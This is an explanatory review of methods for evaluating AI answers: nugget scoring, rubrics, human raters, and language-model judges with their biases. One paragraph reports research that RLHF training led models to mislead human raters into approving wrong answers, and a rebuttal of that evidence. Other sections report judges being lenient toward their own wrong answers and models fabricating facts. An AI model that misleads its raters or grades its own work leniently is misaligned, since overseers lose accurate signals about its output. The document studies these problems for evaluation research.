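When a question has no single good answer, an evaluator can list what a good answer should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organised by the US standards institute NIST, introduced this method in 2003. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists "nuggets", each a fact that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor marks each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is welcome but not essential, and then checks which nuggets each answer contains, however they are worded.

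This is how the method might score the four-sentence Frankenstein answer, which gave the author, the missing name, March 1818 and 2,000 copies:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | Vital | Yes |
| It first came out in 1818 | Vital | Yes |
| The first edition did not name the author | Okay | Yes |
| The first edition had three volumes | Okay | No |

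The answer contains both vital nuggets, so its vital score is 2/2. Its score over all nuggets is 3/4. The wrong month and the invented print run affect neither figure, because nugget scores measure only recall. If the assessor had written "January 1818", the vital score would drop to 1/2.

Writing nuggets by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question in 2024. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automated the process with GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant passages in turn and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. The model then reads each answer and marks every nugget as fully contained, partly contained or absent. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully contained.

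The researchers tested this on 45 sets of answers from the 2024 TREC track on retrieval-augmented generation. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.887 between the automatic scores and scores from human assessors who had edited the model's draft nuggets. If there were no ties, the two methods agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs. τ was 0.727 when the assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, though this comparison covered only 20 questions.

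Agreement was much weaker on single questions. In the comparison with edited nuggets, τ averaged 0.490 per question, which means that about 75% of pairs were in the same order. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the nuggets and the model only checked which answers contained them. The automatic method is therefore useful for ranking systems over many questions, but a poor guide to why a particular answer failed.

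### Rubrics

A rubric differs from a list of nuggets in that its criteria carry different numbers of points and can deduct them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria that physicians wrote for it. Agnoli and colleagues give two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and

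score = (points for all criteria met) / (highest total possible).

A small rubric for the Frankenstein question could look like this. The first answer is the same four-sentence one as before, and the second is "Percy Shelley wrote it, and it came out in 1818."

| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Mary Shelley as the author | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Gives 1818 as the year | +5 | +5 | +5 |
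| Mentions that the first edition was anonymous | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Attributes the novel to Percy Shelley | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Score | out of 12 | 12/12 = 100% | 1/12 = 8% |

HealthBench compared GPT-4.1, its model judge, with physicians who had graded the same answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which averages the separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between one physician and another. A grader close to the majority view can match individual physicians more often than they match each other, so the higher score doesn't make GPT-4.1 a better judge than a physician. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the 60,896 physician verdicts behind the test concern just 34 criteria that recur across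 many conversations. The test therefore shows little about how GPT-4.1 applies a criterion written for only one conversation.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items they graded, and Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the disagreement. It was concentrated on borderline answers, and the odds of it more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller test conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although most of it remained unexplained.

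Longer answers still have an advantage when graded with rubrics, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, has a length-adjusted score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports this score because length can influence automatic grading.

### Errors nobody listed

The Frankenstein rubric gave full marks to an answer with a wrong month and an invented print run. A rubric can penalise only the errors its author anticipated, and a model can make errors that nobody would anticipate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) identifies nine common faults in rubrics, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Missing criteria are one of these faults. Others include redundant criteria, which reward or penalise the same thing twice, and ungrounded criteria, which require the grader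 to check a fact without supplying it. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the classification to medical tests.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rubrics miss. The researchers took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical tests and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

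Most often, the original answer and its altered copy got the same score. When each original was compared only with its own altered copy, the AUROC was 0.599 on HealthBench, where guessing gives 0.5. It was barely above 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, probably because that benchmark has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics caught least, although clinicians strongly agreed that these could change treatment. The errors were artificial, so the figures don't show how often real answers contain such mistakes. But a hundredfold overdose can leave the score unchanged, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats the score as a measure of safety.

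Adding criteria for known types of error helped. With a criterion against fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented studies, but it also often flagged real ones, especially those published after its training. Checking claims one by one against search results also caught many of the errors that rubrics had missed, but it flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody had established whether those claims were wrong.

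Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, uses a much stricter rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in 2026. One sample task has 57 criteria, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that one missed risk could ruin a deal, so a memo that covers eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful. This rule guards against omissions, but an answer could still meet every criterion and contain an invented clause.

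The *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a version that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private tasks, closes that gap. Graders check each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task. A single "material hallucination", meaning an error against those documents that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of three model judges who find that the work meets every criterion.

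In early December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the highest score, 20.8%. It met 94.4% of the criteria and averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. The all-or-nothing rule would keep scores low even without hallucinations, since a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them only about 10% of the time. But the rule alone would not explain why Muse Spark met more criteria than Astra and scored less than half as much. Fabrication is a likely reason, though the criteria Astra missed may also have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

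This approach resolves the objection when a task comes with a fixed set of documents. A health question has no such set, so the checker must first find reliable evidence. The rule also means that one mistaken flag removes all credit for an otherwise perfect answer.

### How well models apply rubrics

Even a complete rubric depends on a judge who can tell whether an answer meets each criterion. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricEval* with 3,486 single verdicts on whether a response had followed an instruction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easier cases but only 56% on the harder ones, over which several model judges had repeatedly disagreed. On the harder cases, o3 scored 85%, but this is probably inflated because o3 was one of the two models used to determine the correct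 verdicts for those cases.

Newer graders do better in some settings. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, GPT-5.1 as a grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another. But good answers seem to be harder to grade than bad ones. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on reports from three research systems. Kappa between the two judges was 0.65 for the weakest system, 0.40 for the strongest, and 0.31 on the most important criteria for the strongest system.

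*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying vague rubrics without using human verdicts made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Other studies it reviews found that concrete examples and a separate request for each criterion tend to help, while more complex rubrics make results worse.

Model judges also share many of their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. The vendors' more expensive models repeated these errors too. Averaging several judges, as Harvey LAB-AA does, removes only the mistakes they don't share.

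On HealthBench's shared criteria, the three language models matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time. They matched human ratings of long answers to ELI5 questions 65% to 72% of the time. A baseline that used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer, and not the answer's text, scored 68%, and none of the models differed from it significantly. Disagreement among the human raters may partly explain this result, since individual raters matched the average of the others only 55% of the time.

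## People as judges of answers

The meta-evaluations of ROUGE-L, nuggets and rubric grades all used human verdicts as the standard. The argument for this is that people are the ones who read the answers and no formula defines a good one, so if a metric's scores differ from human verdicts, the metric must be wrong.

For some qualities of an answer, human judgment is the standard almost by definition. Only readers can settle whether an answer is clear to them, and a company that wants to know which of two answers its customers prefer has to ask them. But the truth of a claim does not depend on how many readers accept it. *Frankenstein* did not come out in March 1818, even if every reader believes it did. Human verdicts can stand in for truth only if judges can tell true claims from false ones, competent judges agree, and features unrelated to truth do not sway them.

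### What judges know

Many labels come from crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers look for seven kinds of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The researchers told the workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%.

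Inattention doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a related experiment, the researchers planted responses to the wrong prompt, and workers rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. But workers could spot an off-topic response at a glance, without the search needed to check a fact. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses and typically over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

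Recruiting people who call themselves experts may not help. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English got 68.5% right, and those who did not got 69.0%. Local students, who were not native speakers, got 80.8%. Selecting for claimed expertise probably did not help because the recruitment site's description of expertise was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics.

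Even specialists can do badly on hard material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with PhD-level training to check claims in long reports by AI research agents. Each specialist worked on subjects close to their own publications. The claims included 143 hidden test items with known answers, and the study's organisers had inserted errors into 120 of them. The specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly, or 60.8%. Only 23 of the test items were sound, so at least 33 of the 56 mistakes were on claims with inserted errors. These errors imitated subtle faults in real reports, such as a missing qualification or a misread source, so the specialists might do better on ordinary claims.

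Occasionally one person knows more about a subject than any reference work. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for a biography of himself and marked the false statements. He is a software researcher whom few people outside the field would know. Of the 33 models in the ranking, 13 made no errors and Grok 4 made nine. GPT-4 gave his year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981. Grok 4 wrongly listed photography among his interests, and a DeepSeek model credited him with a tool that his former students had built without him.

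An outside checker could probably look up the year of his doctorate, which several models got wrong. But one who found nothing about photography could only report a lack of evidence, and might well accept the claim about the tool because it came from people so close to him. Judges could therefore count different numbers of errors in the same biography, even if they all worked carefully.

Monperrus also tested whether models could do the checking. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.93 and GPT-4o-mini only 0.29. However, each model received a list of the errors he had found across the biographies and only had to spot them in the text, so none could have found an error he had missed.

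He calls his knowledge of his own life "perfect ground truth", but knowing the facts does not settle how to count errors. He counts eight errors for GPT-4 in his discussion and seven in his ranking. The counts also depend on how much each model wrote. The shortest biography had no errors, while the longest, about eight times as long, had at least ten. The study used one subject, one prompt and one judge, so it is better evidence about judging than about which models fabricate least.

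### Why judges disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd workers' verdicts on the truth of statements with those of experts, and examines the statements that workers misjudged most often. Random answers made up 27 of the 186 judgments examined in the first of four batches, and 166 of the 220 in the last. The other errors had more to do with the statements. Some workers found no relevant information and guessed, and others found evidence about only part of the statement. In some cases, most workers had found an article rating the statement false but chose a rating in the middle of the scale.

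Random mistakes make a metric look worse than it is. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the metric is right on a share a of the items, and each human label is wrong with probability e, regardless of whether the metric is right. The metric matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect metric scores 90%. Metrics that are right 95% and 85% of the time score 86% and 78%, so the better metric still scores higher, but by 8 points instead of 10. In training, random mistakes also tend to cancel out if there are enough labels. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful, because a metric can learn the pattern and then score higher for repeating it.

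Like faulty reference answers, faulty labels matter most when scores are already high. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit of TRUE, a set of tests for factual consistency. The three best metrics all appeared to fail on the same 80 examples, but the human label was wrong in 35 of them. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which their automatic checker disagreed with the labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Reviewing only disagreements can't lower the estimate, because it leaves out cases in which the checker and the label are wrong in the same way.

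Careful judges can also want different things from an answer, as Xu and colleagues' experts did, or disagree over borderline cases, as HealthBench's physicians did. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an answer about *Frankenstein* that explains the 1831 revisions, and 40% prefer one that gives only the author and the year. A metric that gives one verdict on the pair can match at most 60% of the readers' votes, however many votes it is trained on. If developers train it on the majority choice, it will favor the fuller answer, which is the wrong verdict for the other 40%.

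When judges disagree because they value different things in an answer, collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement. The evaluator has to ask something narrower, such as which answer covers both parts of the question, or report results separately for different groups of readers. Low agreement is therefore hard to interpret until someone finds out why the judges disagree. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, since judges who consult the same mistaken source will make the same mistake.

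### Citations and a confident tone

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous systems with web search and chosen between the answers. To see which features went with votes, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strengths from paired contests:

log[P(A wins)/P(B wins)] = s_A − s_B + βd.

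Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two systems, and d is the difference between their answers on some feature, put on a common scale. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so an increase of one unit in d multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.209, or about 1.23. For length, β was 0.334.

The researchers then had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a β of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users who want to check an answer have good reason to prefer one with sources, but irrelevant sources don't help them check it. If the invented print run of 2,000 copies came with a link to a page about *Frankenstein* that never mentioned a print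 run, users might still be more likely to vote for the answer because of the link.

These are correlations, and irrelevant citations may be common in answers that users like for other reasons. Users also voted for the answer they preferred, not necessarily the more accurate one. Three experts who reviewed 100 of the conversations agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that disagreement is reasonable, because only the user knows what they wanted.

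Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. They then compared the factual errors that crowd workers reported with those the researchers found.

| Tone requested | Responses with errors, crowd workers | Responses with errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

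The workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, although the researchers found more. Assuming everything the workers flagged was a real error, they caught at most about 57% of the faulty responses in the cautious group and 9% in the authoritative one. The researchers' error rates are rough, since they checked about 60 responses for each style and did not consider themselves an unbiased panel. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. That could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the workers reported more.

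Workers also had trouble separating one fault from another. They rated planted responses to the wrong prompt as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. When other workers gave a single score for overall quality, refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A metric trained on such scores would track refusals more closely than factual accuracy.

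Training models to win human approval could make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that such training led people to approve more wrong answers but barely improved correctness. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) attributed much of this evidence to bugs in the training setup, and did not find the effect when they corrected one of the experiments. They do not dispute the general worry.

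### Procedures that help

Written guidelines define what judges should assess. For *Frankenstein*, a guideline could specify whether a wrong month counts as an error if the user asked only when the book came out. With guidelines, judges can also assess different faults separately. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. Almost half of the answers had a significant problem. Because the criteria were separate, the results show that serious sourcing problems (a third of answers) were more common than major inaccuracies (a fifth). But guidelines don't give judges knowledge they lack, and the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study also had written instructions.

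Judges also need to see the evidence, because they may not look for it. Most of the specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about scholarly papers, did not check whether citations and references were accurate. Huang and colleagues had their specialists judge the same claims again, this time with an AI agent's verdict and its evidence. The specialists corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and made four new ones after the agent misled them. They then had 115 of 143 correct, compared with 104 for the agent alone.

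After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 90.9%. The extra rounds took relatively little of the experts' time, about two-thirds of which had gone to the initial labelling. The risk is that people come to depend on what the agent finds. In the first of these rounds, the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had misjudged.

A common safeguard is to have two annotators judge each item independently and a third person, the adjudicator, settle their disagreements. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and each person is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The two annotators disagree on 18% of items and are both wrong on 1%. The adjudicator gets 10% of the disagreements wrong, or 1.8% of all items, so 2.8% of the final labels are wrong.

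The benefit depends on the annotators making independent errors. Two annotators who both relied on the edition that dates *Frankenstein* to March would agree, so the adjudicator would never see the item. The procedure also takes a lot of work when checking is slow, as it was for HALLUHARD's annotators. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical for specialist reports, because even a researcher from a neighbouring field may find the claims much harder to verify.

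Adding judges does not address variation in the answers themselves. If a model has an independent 5% chance each day of answering a question wrongly, an evaluator who asks once will probably miss the error, but one who asks every day for ten weeks has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Full Fact's daily questions

For the 2026 study *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. The first phase covered 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff wrote benchmark answers and annotated the responses by hand against five criteria: accuracy, clarity about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, whether the answer stayed materially the same over time and across different wordings,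 and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions and not spreading misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Most faults were less obvious. Models presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. They attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a few cases the answers to a question were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

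An evaluator who asked each question once could have missed some of these inconsistencies, and a judge without local knowledge could easily have accepted a rule that applies only in England. Asking the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces up to 1,540 answers per model, but with so few questions, the results are much more informative about how consistently a model answers them than about how often it is wrong in general.

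Full Fact also wrote the benchmark answers against which it judged the models, so an error in one could affect every verdict on that question. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity promised to publish its results in full, and the first report's appendix includes the questions and benchmark answers, which lets outsiders challenge them. This is especially useful for judging civic responsibility, because careful people may disagree about what counts as balanced.

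Daily questioning alone can't show why an answer changed. The model's answers may vary at random, its developer may have updated it, or it may have found a new source. In an earlier trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims shortly before publishing fact checks on them, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some answers improved by drawing on the new articles, but Grok withdrew one false statement about Zohran Mamdani and then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

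OpenAI and Google objected that the trial had reached their models through developer channels, which most people don't use. OpenAI added that some prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the models tested were out of date, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them there. Full Fact replied that it had sampled three Gemini models because it can't tell which version people are using. The objections limit what the trial can establish about the answers that ordinary users receive, though the recorded answers were still wrong.

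## Language models as judges of answers

A model judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict on it. Evaluators usually take a general-purpose model and put the task in a prompt. For the author of *Frankenstein*, it could be as short as this:

> Compare the answer with the reference. Reply CORRECT if they give the same information and INCORRECT if they do not.
>
> Question: Who wrote *Frankenstein*?
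>
> Reference: Mary Shelley
>
> Answer: The author was Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley.

If the evaluator leaves out the reference answer, the judge can rely only on its parametric knowledge. The evaluator can also give the judge retrieved passages to check the answer against, or a rubric.

*GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, distinguishes judges that grade one answer at a time from judges that choose between two. It uses the first kind because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 comparisons per question, while grading each system takes ten grades. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing two answers, which tells the judge to give a short explanation and then "[A]", "[B]" or, for a tie, "[C]". The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but these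 may still affect the verdict.

A program then finds the label in the judge's output. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), the program ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation. The researchers made the judge choose the most probable word at every step so that it would give the same verdict each time. They counted "I don't know" as incorrect in one part of the study and as a separate category in another. Other evaluators allow some randomness, ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict.

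### Is judging easier than answering?

Using a model as a judge makes the most sense when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it in, even without knowing how to solve the equation. A reference answer also makes judging easier, because the judge only has to compare two texts.

Model judges that are given reference answers can agree closely with people. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge matched a human annotator on 98% of sampled answers to questions with a single answer, and on at least 99% for questions with several answers or ambiguous wording. Agreement was lower for legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the judge had official answers for comparison and agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly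 failed 10.8%, often because they lacked detail, even though they were consistent with the facts. As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the human raters.

Graders have more room to disagree about long written answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), model grades for a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. The examiners remarked that the answers looked legitimate until read carefully.

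Without a reference, checking a bare fact is no easier than supplying it. To check the answer "*Frankenstein* came out in March 1818", a judge needs the book's publication date, which is what the question asked for.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much this matters. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions, most of them about business and finance. Three analysts with finance-related degrees labelled each answer, and the researchers dropped answers that received no clear verdict. Model judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which only one was correct. The researchers also checked whether each judge could itself answer the question. The table gives kappa between three of the judges and the analysts.

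| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi-4 judged answers slightly worse than chance on questions it could not answer itself. Those questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons, but giving the judge a human reference answer restored most of the agreement, so missing knowledge must explain much of the gap. An average over all questions can hide this problem if the judge can answer most of them. The judge is then least reliable on the hardest questions, which evaluators often need to tell strong models apart.

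A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a reference, because it will be wrong on the questions where the judge needs help. References written by another model carry the same risk. GPT-4 generated the references that came with MT-Bench, a widely used test. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 of them and found 15 to be wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

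### When the reference contradicts the judge

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do this by replacing references with wrong ones. They used about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions from Google searches), SciQ (school science) and PopQA (facts about people and things), and about 450 from FreshQA (facts that change at different rates).

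For each question, the researchers kept the original reference and added a false one. In a "random swap", the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote two answers in full sentences, one agreeing with each reference. A judge that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the reference in front of it and reject one that doesn't, whichever reference that is. Accuracy is the average of two shares:

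accuracy = ½ (share of matching answers accepted + share of non-matching answers rejected).

A judge that rejects everything therefore scores 50%. All thirteen judges used the grading prompt from SimpleQA. These are the results for random swaps.

| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, swapped reference | Drop on NQ-Open (points) | Drop on PopQA (points) | Drop on FreshQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
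| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 27.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 30.8 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 27.6 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 33.4 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 23.7 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 30.4 | 11.2 | 24.1 |
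| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 23.7 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 14.6 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

GPT-4o's score of 49.8% comes mostly from rejecting answers. With a swapped reference on SciQ, it accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 47.1% of the matching answers, but it also accepted about 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

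Plausible swaps reduced performance less. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%. Larger models were not reliably better, since among the three Qwen-2.5 judges the drop grew with size on SciQ but shrank with size on PopQA.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the judges' own knowledge. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, in cases where the two differed, the drop on NQ-Open almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. This comparison is imperfect because a judge's own answer is also more plausible than a randomly chosen one. However, the drop was also larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Both patterns fit the explanation, because judges have probably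 learned more about famous people and stable facts.

The judges' written reasoning also suggests that they override the reference answer. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference had been swapped to the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the answer matched the reference, but objected that the enemy should be Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect. The researchers read 50 cases in which asking for reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that the judge had overridden the reference in all of them.

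Changing the prompt did not solve the problem for GPT-4o. On SciQ with random swaps, its drop was 48.7 points with the usual prompt. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points, while adding worked examples left it almost unchanged at 49.2. Asking for reasoning before the verdict increased the drop to 66.2 points, although it helped with plausible swaps. A grading prompt from earlier work by Kamalloo and colleagues produced a drop of 74.3 points.

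The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of model judges, but that is hard to accept when GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. The thinking versions of Qwen-3, which generate extended reasoning before they answer, also did better than the ordinary versions of the same size. Training a model to reason seems to help here, whereas asking GPT-4o to reason did not.

Every swapped reference in this study was false, so a judge that rejected "Bing Russell" was right about *The Jungle Book* but wrong about whether the two texts matched. Overriding a reference can be useful, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice a wrong reference and still grade the answer correctly. More often, though, a wrong reference led their judges to reject correct answers, and a slightly wrong reference could make grading worse than having no reference. The two studies may differ because Lee and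 colleagues asked about well-known facts, while the judges could not answer many of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions. In either case, the final score does not show whether a given verdict was based on the reference or on the judge's memory.

This matters most when the reference is newer than the judge. Suppose the judge learned from modern editions that *Frankenstein* came out in March 1818, and the test's makers have since corrected their reference to January. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o could mark "January 1818" wrong, penalising a model for giving the corrected date. Judges tended to accept the reference when a fact changes often, which is partly reassuring. The risk is greater for facts that looked settled when the judge was trained but have since been corrected.

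### Position, length and the judge's own answers

Some of a judge's errors depend on how an answer looks or where it came from. A judge comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first. The usual precaution is to repeat the comparison with the order reversed, so that a judge that always picks the first answer chooses each answer once. Many evaluators don't do this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that only eight reported calibrating the judge, a category that includes reversing the order and checking for a preference for length.

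Xian and colleagues found that model judges can also favour longer answers. A second model that checks the judge can similarly favour longer judgments. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a system in which this happened until its designers corrected for it.

Judges may also be lenient towards their own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges on average passed a larger share of their own wrong answers than of wrong answers from other models. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or used one they had written, and a human-written reference reduced it.

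### Judging against retrieved passages

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, looked for the same leniency in retrieval-augmented generation. For each of 300 questions, they had a language model change one important claim wherever it appeared in the supporting passages. In one example, the original passage says that attendance in the American women's basketball league rose 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the altered passage says 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed or which model had written the answer.

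The main analysis covers the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the checks. Across the nine combinations of writer and judge, F1 ranged from 79.7 to 87.9. It averaged 84.4 when a model judged its own answers and 83.4 otherwise. That comparison mixes leniency with differences in difficulty, since all three judges did worst on Grok's answers. Selvam and Ghosh therefore compared the judges on the same answer:

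Δ = Y_own − ½ (Y_1 + Y_2),

where Y is 1 if a judge flags an error and 0 if it doesn't, Y_own belongs to the model that wrote the answer, and Y_1 and Y_2 belong to the other two. Averaged over the answers that had adopted the false claim, Δ was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 1.7. The judges caught errors in their own answers about as often as the other judges did.

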